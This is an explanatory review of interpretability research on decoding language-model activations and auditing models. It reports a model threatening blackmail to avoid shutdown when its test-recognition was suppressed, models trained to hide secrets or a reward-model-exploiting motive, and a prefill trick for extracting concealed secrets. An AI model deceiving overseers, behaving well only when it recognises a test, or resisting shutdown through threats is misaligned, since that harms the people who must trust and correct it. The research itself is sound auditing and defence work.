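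Gao's best evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. In 2022 researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues have since trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. He reports that about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity in these models, and that a person can often understand such a circuit in a day.

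The test of these circuits is also slightly stricter than usual. Researchers usually disable a component by setting it to its average value instead of zero. If they average over prompts for one task, the average may carry useful information, such as that a name should come next. Gao's team averages over all the training text, which removes most of that information.

As Gao says, the comparison is not entirely fair, because his team built new models to be easy to understand while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. He also accepts that the method can't scale to frontier models. He plans to build a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, learn which patterns recur inside it, and use them to design better methods for larger models. He wants the early methods to impose few preconceptions on what researchers find, which is close to Sutton's advice. But the later methods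 would build in structure that people had discovered, which Sutton warns against.

A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal is possible, arguing that models absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because each answer depends on there being no hidden structure elsewhere that would change it. Partial explanations are also hard to test. When researchers disable a component, other parts of the network compensate, and some attention heads make the correct answer less likely, so an experiment can make an important part look unimportant. The commenter still wanted the research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely than other approaches to carry over to very different AI systems.

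Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that if developers train against every warning sign a monitoring tool detects, they also encourage the model to hide such signs. If they understood the cause, they could correct the fault itself, and this approach might be harder to evade. The commenter thought the programme could take ten years and expected AI systems to do much of the work.

### Reading unspoken concepts without training a decoder

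In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a tool that translates activations into words without a trained decoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens works reasonably well in late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones, where the model represents things differently.

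The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference with a matrix. For each layer l, the researchers calculate how much a small change to an activation h at one token would change the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. They then average over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Multiplying an activation by Jₗ estimates its effect on the end of the network, and the model's usual output step turns the result into a ranking of tokens:

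scores = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

Here W is the matrix that normally produces the logits, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Setting Jₗ to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to output, whether immediately or later.

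The ranking often includes words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it includes "spider". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" made the model answer 6 instead of 8. In another test, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The swaps show that the model used these concepts, which a list of words alone wouldn't show.

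The directions in the lens never account for more than a tenth of the variance in a model's activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into the part the lens captures, typically 6 or 7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different one using only one of the two parts. The new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used the lens part, compared with 5% when they used the remaining 93% or so.

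The tuned lens, an older method, also uses a matrix for each layer, but it trains the matrix to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with it bears directly on the bitter lesson, because training on the output sounds like the more scalable approach. They found the tuned lens less useful for finding unspoken middle steps than either the Jacobian lens or the plain logit lens. It did well on its training objective, but because it was trained to predict the output, it tended to skip ahead to the answer and miss the step researchers were looking for.

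The tool has also been useful in safety tests. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never used this information for blackmail, but early in the prompt the lens ranked "fake" and "fictional" highly, which suggests that the model recognised a test. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers suppressed the directions for such words, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

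In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers its rankings are mostly noise. Like an SAE, it gives a list without showing how the items relate. Its main results didn't depend much on how many prompts the researchers averaged over, so more computation may not improve it much. Sutton would expect a method that scales to overtake it. For now, it shows that a good idea about what to measure can still produce a useful way to read activations with very little computation.

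### An opaque reader

A decoder is itself a large neural network that nobody fully understands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their verbalizer as a black box and say that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description. A decoder could therefore succeed as Deep Blue did, without giving researchers the explanation they wanted. Reliable answers may be enough for a company deciding whether to release a model. They are less useful to someone who wants to know why a safety method works, unless together they form an explanation that person can understand.

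Opaque systems can still teach people things. Researchers at DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations and used them to choose chess positions for four grandmasters to study. The grandmasters then got better at solving positions of the same kind. AlphaZero had learned something about chess that people could learn too, but the researchers had to examine its internals to find it and then design a way to teach it.

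Steinhardt agrees with Gao that something should understand the whole network, but he would train an assistant to do it. He answers the opacity objection by requiring the assistant, as part of its training, to make its knowledge available to people. One way to do this is to build in a communication bottleneck like the one in a predictive concept decoder. He suggests the bottleneck could eventually carry logical formulas as well as lists, which would let it express how concepts combine. On this view, sparse features are valuable mainly because people can inspect them.

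The bottleneck makes it easier to trace an answer, but people still rely on automatically written labels to interpret the concepts. The results from random networks show that such labels can easily score well without describing anything the model learned. The list of concepts also does not show how the answering model reached its conclusion.

Steinhardt also proposes rewarding the assistant for helping people. It could make claims that people can test, or get more reward when a person who has read its answers does better at some task, such as predicting what the model will do next. This comes closest to scoring the assistant on human understanding, but it is slow because people take time to read and respond, so he suggests that a language model could stand in for them during training. The assistant would then learn to help that language model, which may follow explanations that people can't,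 or already know things that people would need explained.

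## Whether decoders improve with more training

The claim that decoders already improve with more training could mean that their training loss falls, which shows only that they get better at their training task. It could also mean that they score higher on simple tests with known answers, such as whether a passage is in English. Or it could mean that they get better at auditing, where the answer is information the target model has, or something it does, that doesn't appear in its text. The bitter-lesson argument depends on improvement at auditing. Good performance on the training task doesn't guarantee this, just as the Go network that best predicted expert moves was not the one that played best.

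### What a steady rise in reconstruction costs

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do get better at their training task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the fraction of variance explained (FVE) grows roughly linearly in the logarithm of the number of training steps, s:

FVE ≈ a + b · log₁₀(s)

Here b is the gain from training ten times as long. Suppose an NLA has an FVE of 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.6 after 1,000. It would reach 0.7 after 10,000 steps. The first gain of 0.1 took 900 extra steps, and the second would take 9,000. If the price of computation halves every two years, a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to wait between six and seven years to afford each further gain of 0.1.

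This trend can't continue forever, because an FVE can't exceed 1. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. That removed slightly more than half of the error left after the warm start. A second gain of the same size would bring the FVE to 1.04, so the gain from a tenfold increase in training must eventually shrink.

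An NLA can also get much of this score by quoting the original text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version on activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the basic NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text alone. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA itself, so much of the reconstruction is possible without any account of what the target model is doing. The quoting did little visible harm to that NLA's scores on other tests.

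Making a decoder larger has less consistent effects than training it for longer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a decoder that can read activations from several models. For each model, a separate network called an adapter converts an activation into a series of vectors, which the decoder reads as if they were tokens. Increasing the number of vectors from 64 to 128 nearly doubled one adapter's size, to about a billion parameters, but raised its held-out loss from 1.69 to 1.74. Another type of adapter, with a quarter as many parameters, had the lowest loss, 1.64. Using a larger language model as the decoder generally improved the answers, but the questions were about the topic, facts or gist of a passage, so a decoder could answer them all by recovering the text.

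### More data and more kinds of data

The main evidence on activation oracles comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained them on increasingly large mixtures of data. The first contained only questions about system prompts, the second added yes/no classification, and the third added predicting nearby text. They compared these oracles with untrained models on twelve combinations of model and evaluation, covering three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5. The evaluations included simple classification tasks and audits such as finding a Taboo model's secret word. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of the twelve and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

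Each mixture was both larger and more varied than the one before, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and variety. Karvonen and colleagues tried to separate them on one model, Qwen3-8B. They trained one oracle on 400,000 examples of system-prompt questions and classification. They trained a second on the same number of examples, 60% of which were text prediction, and a third on the full million examples.

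The second oracle beat the first on most evaluations despite training on far fewer questions and answers, which suggests variety in the training data helps. The third beat the second, which suggests quantity helps too. This is reasonable evidence for the supporters' premise, but it covers only one model and a 2.5-fold increase in data.

The benefit varied widely between models. On the questions about invented people, more data helped the open models' oracles, but the Claude oracle's results differed by no more than the margin of error across training mixtures. On three tests with models that keep secrets, oracles trained only on system-prompt questions were about as good as the best purpose-built interpretability tools. The full mixture raised those scores further and made training less fragile. On the test of which gender a model assumed its user to be, the narrowly trained oracle scored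 91% at its best learning rate (the size of each training update) and 65% at its second best.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried training oracles to explain sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, using about 45,000 automatically written explanations that cost around $1,000 to produce. The results were mixed, and they left this data out of the final recipe.

Some choices that involve no extra training matter as much. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions found the Taboo word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when given only the activation at the start of the assistant's reply. Measuring the effect of training requires holding such choices fixed, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer has no easy way to tell which choice is best.

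Huang and colleagues report that predictive concept decoders also improve with data. With more training text, automatic descriptions of the decoders' concepts scored higher, and the decoders did better on later tasks. The task improvement is more convincing, because SAEs trained on random networks can also get high description scores.

### NLAs on tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain. For all three, scores rose with the FVE. Some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so reconstruction training removed less than a fifth of its errors. Most of its ability on this test apparently came from the warm start, in which it learned to imitate another model's guesses.

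Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the small gain. The activation may not contain the relevant information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard for any verbalizer to put into words. They point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are useful for comparing checkpoints of the same NLA, but they don't show that it has found anything a reader of the text would miss.

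Reconstruction is also a poor guide to which of two NLAs for different models is more useful. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 throughout training, yet it ended with the best score on four of the five tests. That may be because Opus is a stronger model with more informative activations, or because it is better at describing them. Within a single run, the descriptions became less well written as the FVE rose, while their rate of false claims stayed about the same.

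One of their experiments used a task closer to auditing to track the NLA over the course of its training. The researchers used a model organism made from Haiku 3.5, which had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It hid this motive from users. They ran the NLA on nine prompts, which ranged from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe, and counted terms related to the motive. The terms generally became more common as training went on, but their frequency spiked sharply about halfway through, and the researchers can't explain why. An auditor using the checkpoint from the middle of the run would have seen more of these terms than one using a somewhat later checkpoint.

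### When auditing scores stop following reconstruction

Bazzani and Mossing examined most directly whether decoders improve with more training. They designed tests that resemble audits but have known answers, then ran them throughout the training of 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, three for each of four recipes. Each training run lasted 500 iterations and used 128,000 activations, with eight descriptions per activation.

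One group of tests covers latent knowledge, which is information that helps a model predict text but that it can't or won't state when asked. The researchers collected blog posts by authors of known ages, prose written between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by people with nine different native languages. They removed any document that gave away its answer. Qwen was asked to identify the author's age group, the period or the writer's native language, using either the document or NLA descriptions of a few activations from it. The researchers phrased the request in 32 ways, and for almost all of them Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

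This result is striking because the descriptions came from a reader built from Qwen itself. But it probably depends on Qwen being fairly weak. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it just read the documents, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

Another test measures whether an NLA's description reveals why a model made a mistake. Qwen is given 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. If it gets the last question wrong, the researchers ask it again without the square. The hint influenced Qwen if it now answers correctly, but not if it gives the same wrong answer. A language model then reads the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimates whether the hint influenced the answer. The text looks the same in both cases, so recovering it is not enough to tell them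 apart.

In a test based on the MATH benchmark, Qwen has to answer a problem immediately, without writing out any steps. A judge checks whether the description mentions a technique that could plausibly have led to the answer, such as Vieta's formula. Such a mention shows that the description is sensible, but not that Qwen used the technique. The researchers also looked for the secret words of 20 Taboo models and for concepts they had added to Qwen's activations.

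Every score rose sharply during the first 100 iterations. After that, the results diverged:

| Test | What the description should reveal | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | The secret word | Kept rising for most of training |
| Added concepts | The concept that researchers put into the activation | Kept rising for most of training |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused the mistake | Little change |
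| Blog author | The author's age group | Little change |
| Historical period | When the author wrote the passage | Fell |
| MATH | A plausible method for the problem | Fell |

Reconstruction kept improving throughout training, but on the last two tests, further training made the NLAs less useful to an auditor.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations, which have different consequences for the bitter-lesson argument. The first is that some information isn't in the activations, so no amount of training can recover it. This would fit the test of hint influence, where neither longer training nor any change of recipe improved results. The test requires a decoder to tell what Qwen would have done without the hint, and a model may have no reason to represent that. Age may be a similar case, since even Opus 4.8 is much worse at judging a blogger's age from the text than at judging a writer's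 period or native language.

Another possibility is that the activations contain the information but the training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it. Descriptions in these experiments could have at most 150 tokens. Early in training, almost any relevant statement helps the reconstructor. Later, the verbalizer does better by replacing a statement about the period with something that improves the reconstruction more, such as a quotation from the text. If so, more computation makes the problem worse. Longer descriptions might help by leaving room for both, but they would take more computation to produce and more time to read.

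The third explanation is that the training does reward reporting the information, but the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to do it. The steady gains on Taboo and on added concepts suggest this. Training for longer with the same objective would work as supporters hope only if this explanation is correct.

All three could be true of different tests, and the experiment was small, with one eight-billion-parameter model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that decoders improve with more training. An auditor could avoid the decline by choosing an early checkpoint, but only with a test that shows which checkpoint is best. Researchers have to design such tests, and Bazzani and Mossing recommend using many of them, because results on one are a poor guide to results on the others.

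### Gains from changing the recipe

Changes to the recipe often helped more than extra training. The basic NLA reads one activation from layer 24, but for six of the Taboo models, including those with the secret words "smile" and "moon", it found the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, which it had never trained on. The version that reads 28 layers at once did better than the basic one on these models and about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text raised the score on historical period and made little difference elsewhere.

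The reward for truthful descriptions, which the researchers used only for a final 50 iterations, works by having Claude Opus 4.8 give each description a score s from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward then becomes

reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

so a score of 5 changes nothing, and the highest and lowest scores add or subtract β. The researchers chose β so that the new term caused about half of the variation in the reward. To judge what a description says about upcoming text, Opus compares it with four continuations sampled from a language model.

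This short phase made the NLA's claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the NLA mentioned added concepts less often. One example shows why the researchers did not use such a reward throughout training. Given a passage announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the basic NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the judge throughout avoided the mistake by writing only "likely university setting". Here, too, training for longer on a reasonable objective gave a worse result than training on it briefly.

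Oracles show a similar pattern. For *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues trained every version on 50 million tokens, so any improvement had to come from the recipe. They tested each version on AObench, a set of 11 evaluations they designed, where guessing scores 0. The standard recipe scored 0.244. Replacing only the system-prompt questions raised the score to 0.310, and replacing only the web text in the prediction task with the target model's own writing raised it to 0.274. All their changes together, which included using activations from five neighbouring layers and injecting them more strongly, raised it to 0.435.

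Despite that increase, Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. They think the new oracles are better mainly because their answers are more specific and contain fewer obvious inventions, which part of AObench measures. For example, doubling the injection strength hardly changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. Such improvements make an oracle more pleasant to use and easier to check, but don't necessarily let it read anything new.

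They also observed that most of the improvement on their evaluations came within the first 10% of training. Researchers can therefore test ideas with short training runs, but the remaining 90% seems to have added fairly little. Reinforcement learning from a language model's judgements raised some scores and lowered others. The difficulty was getting the judge to identify good answers, which more training of the oracle doesn't solve.

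Computation can also go into answering questions, not just training. On the Taboo task, one oracle found the secret word 46.6% of the time from a single activation. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of them. Supplying more activations also helped. When the researchers asked why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the average correctness score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with fifty. Sutton's lesson covers search as well as learning, and repeated sampling is at least a crude way of using computation to make answers more reliable, though it can't correct an error that the oracle makes every time.

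### Too much of one kind of practice

Training a decoder on one task can make it worse at another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 NLA as activation oracles. Later checkpoints did not consistently make better oracles, and the checkpoint from the end of the warm start, before any reinforcement learning, sometimes beat them. Later checkpoints should have done better if reconstruction taught a general skill of reading activations.

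Too much of the simpler preparation, in which a model writes out the text before an activation, can also be harmful. The researchers varied it from 16,000 to 3 million examples, then trained every version on the same questions. Even after this later training, the oracles prepared with 2 and 3 million examples tried to write out the preceding text instead of answering the question on one evaluation.

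This failure should be fixable. Karvonen and colleagues mix text prediction with questions from the start, and Bauer and colleagues recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks, because their oracles otherwise forgot what they had learned. But text prediction is the easiest data to scale, since it is available in unlimited amounts and good questions about activations are not. The failure shows that adding only text prediction can eventually leave the questions with too little influence on training.

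### A scaling law for a model of activations

For a closer match to the pattern Sutton described, we have to look at a system that produces no language at all. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate realistic activations, much as image generators learn to produce realistic pictures. They mix a real activation z₀ with random noise ε:

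z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

Here t is the proportion of noise, between 0 and 1. The network receives z and t and learns to estimate ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate an activation, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Unlike an SAE, it doesn't require an activation to be a sum of a few directions.

The researchers trained networks with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on a billion activations from a small Llama model. The training loss followed

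L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C⁻⁰·¹⁶⁹

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The loss can't fall below 0.52 however long the training, so only the second term is reducible. A hundred times more computation divides this term by 100⁰·¹⁶⁹, or about 2.2. At 10¹⁷ operations, for example, the formula gives a loss 0.58 above the floor, and at 10¹⁹ it gives one 0.27 above. Halving the reducible loss takes about 60 times more computation.

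These gains take a lot of computation, as they do for NLAs. But Luo and colleagues also found that the loss was a good guide to usefulness, which the NLA results don't show. They first tested the generator on steering vectors, which often make a model's writing incoherent when added at high strength, because the altered activations no longer resemble any the model would produce. Adding some noise and letting the generator remove it makes the activations realistic again while keeping most of the intended effect. In another test, the researchers took 113 yes/no questions about text and looked for a single neuron in the generator that could answer each one. On both tests, performance improved with computation and closely followed the loss. The generator's neurons also did better on the yes/no questions than SAE features or the Llama model's neurons.

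This supports the general idea that learned methods can keep improving at interpretability tasks without built-in assumptions about structure, but it doesn't favour language decoders in particular. People have to interpret the generator's neurons in the same way as SAE features, and SAE losses also follow power laws. The yes/no questions are also simple tests with known answers, so the result doesn't show whether the generator would help an auditor find something nobody had thought to ask about.

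The decoder results above are not enough to fit a similar law to auditing performance. The controlled comparison by Karvonen and colleagues has only two amounts of data with the same mixture, and a curve of this form could not describe scores that rise and then fall, as two of Bazzani and Mossing's did. Bauer and colleagues found what they call a very strong scaling law when oracles predicted nearby text, but it applied to the training loss. They warn that an oracle can lower this loss by learning surface statistics of text, without improving on their evaluations. The Taboo and added-concept tests seem most likely to yield a law for auditing, since their scores were still rising late in training. However, researchers had planted the answers in both tests, and it is unclear whether a secret that a model acquired by accident would become easier to read at the same rate.

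## How decoders compare with hand-built tools, and what they cost

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should choose between methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. The most important questions, such as whether a model is deceiving its users, rarely have known answers. They therefore recommend measuring progress on proxy tasks, which resemble the real problem but have answers that researchers can check. They also recommend trying simple methods before elaborate ones. By this standard, a decoder's opacity matters only if it makes the answers less useful. An auditor can also read the transcript or ask the model more questions, so decoders should be compared with these methods as well as with dictionaries and circuits.

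Most direct comparisons are auditing games. Researchers give a model a secret, then measure how often an auditor, usually another language model, uncovers it with and without a tool. The tool's uplift is the increase in the auditor's success rate.

### Secrets planted by fine-tuning

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on four audits, three of which involve models that conceal information. The first group, the Taboo models, hides a word. The second learned the user's gender during fine-tuning but denies having this information. The third receives an extra instruction in base64, an encoding people can't read at a glance, and follows it without mentioning it.

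The comparison uses Cywiński and colleagues' results for five tools that look inside the model and five black-box tools that use only its text. The oracle beat the best internal tool on all three tasks. The gap was large on Taboo (21% against 4%) but smaller on the hidden instructions (59% against 52%).

In the best black-box method, a researcher begins the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. A model trained not to reveal a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing the user's message. This method requires no training and no access to activations, and it beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

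The fourth audit concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice, or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, and an auditing agent had to work out what each model had learned. For a given prompt x, the agent's tools worked from the difference

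Δ = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_original(x)

which removes most of what the prompt itself contributes. The oracle's rival was the Activation Difference Lens. It uses Patchscopes and the logit lens to turn Δ into words, and it also adds Δ to the model's activations to exaggerate the effect of the fine-tuning on what the model writes. Its designers tuned the strength of this addition for each task, using about 100 samples of the model's writing.

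The oracle roughly matched the lens without that tuning, so it equalled or beat the best earlier method on three of the four audits. But the emergent-misalignment test may have been unable to distinguish good tools from very good ones. An agent earned 2 points out of 5 for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. Only one of the six models misbehaved more widely, so it is unclear whether an agent could have scored higher on the other five.

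*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., October 2026) reports a similar audit of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and includes a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The black-box agent could send up to five prompts to each of the two models, while the agents with internal tools sent none. The table gives scores on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over five runs.

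| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The lens, which has no trained parts, did best on average. Its lead over the oracle is weak evidence because only three models were tested, but the result goes against the expectation that a trained decoder will read a difference better than a few engineered steps. The NLA did worse partly because its descriptions usually opened with a text's genre and format and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the grading agent took the genre to be the main finding.

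The NLA had also never trained on differences between activations, but it described them surprisingly well. In a test based on word analogies, the researchers combined activations as in "king − man + woman" and checked whether the NLA's description contained the fourth word, "queen". At the most informative token, it did 80 to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and it almost never contained the subtracted word.

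Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the NLA further on analogies and on differences from six Taboo models, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven other Taboo models, its descriptions named the secret 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. In most cases, they mentioned the other models' secrets less than 2% of the time, so the NLA had not simply learned to list likely words. A second NLA, for Gemma 3 12B, improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. A lack of suitable training may therefore explain part of an NLA's disadvantage on this kind of audit, although the training again depended on secrets that researchers had planted.

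### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

The most demanding game involving an NLA uses the model organism made from Claude Haiku 3.5, which exploits the biases of reward models and hides that motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took it from an earlier auditing study, whose researchers trained it in two stages. First, they added invented documents to its pretraining data. These described a fictional University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

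The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it had no knowledge of earlier versions of this game. It could talk to the model organism and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a search tool for the training data. The NLA and the SAE were trained only on generic text and read the same layer, just below the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias.

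Claude Opus 4.6 graded the report the agent submitted at the end of each investigation. To win, the report had to establish that the model organism knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Noticing that the model put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus agreed with them, then left the instructions unchanged. They had also added a clause giving more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which an earlier version had undervalued. The clause helps any tool that reads activations, including the SAE.

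According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA over the reply. Some descriptions called the behaviour a known bias of reward models, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Agents with the SAE found a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing that connected it to the other odd behaviours.

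The NLA also raised the win rate when agents could search all of the training data, though agents did better with the pretraining data alone. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to have started. With only the pretraining data, they searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and adding an NLA brought no benefit. NLAs helped agents connect the odd behaviours they found to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number found.

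This is the best evidence so far that a decoder can beat a dictionary at something resembling a real audit, where an auditor often won't have the relevant training data or won't know which part of it matters. Still, the agents with an NLA failed in at least 85% of their attempts.

#### Whether the SAE had a fair chance

The verbalizer began as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already held what the organism had learned about the Oxford paper. The SAE was trained on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. In an earlier version of the game, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The SAE's poor result may therefore reflect its training data more than the limits of SAEs.

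Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an auditor of a real model would also start the NLA from that model, so the experiment is a reasonable comparison of what the two tools offer a company auditing its own model. It is weaker evidence that a decoder reads activations better, because a verbalizer with the organism's weights might add information that the activation lacks. If an activation represents only that the recipe contains chocolate, the verbalizer might supply the connection to reward models from those weights, and the auditor would still succeed.

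One way to find out would be to start the verbalizer from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the Oxford documents. The Taboo results of Blasi Núñez and colleagues give some idea of what to expect. Their NLAs came from the original models and had learned none of the secrets, but they still recovered the hidden word from activation differences for most of the fine-tuned models. This worked even at tokens before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need a clever prompt. However, a single word is much easier to recover than a motive behind dozens of behaviours.

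### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave conspicuous traces. An auditor of a Taboo model, for example, can check the start of the assistant's turn for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary models, however, strange behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same tools could explain such behaviour. Several of them had developed activation oracles or NLAs, so they would hardly have hoped for a negative result.

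They built an automated pipeline that gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 flags an unexpected behaviour, then makes about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt to isolate its cause, with a new batch of responses after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random · max) + min

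Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names probably caused it.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because Opus had picked each of those edits as worth testing.

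A language model then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

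| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues tried different numbers of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

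The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus became less accurate on true claims (from 73% to 63%) and more accurate on false ones (from 74% to 81%), because it tended to conclude from the descriptions that an edit would have no effect. Its overall accuracy, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, went from about 73% to 72%.

In one of the NLA's successes, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would matter from 50% to 25%.

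In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Opus favoured this explanation after reading the transcript alone, but the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, which led Opus to doubt it.

Most descriptions mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge searched the NLA descriptions for 479 of the true claims and found one that stated the cause outright for only three claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only estimates raised the AUROC by just 0.001. An auditor can get most of the same information by reading the transcript.

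The researchers discuss several possible explanations for the result. One is that activations don't contain the causal relationship, in which case an auditor would need circuits or the model's weights. Another is that activations contain it but current tools don't report it. Bazzani and Mossing found that no change to their recipe helped NLAs detect the influence of a misleading hint, and they cite the study in support of the first explanation.

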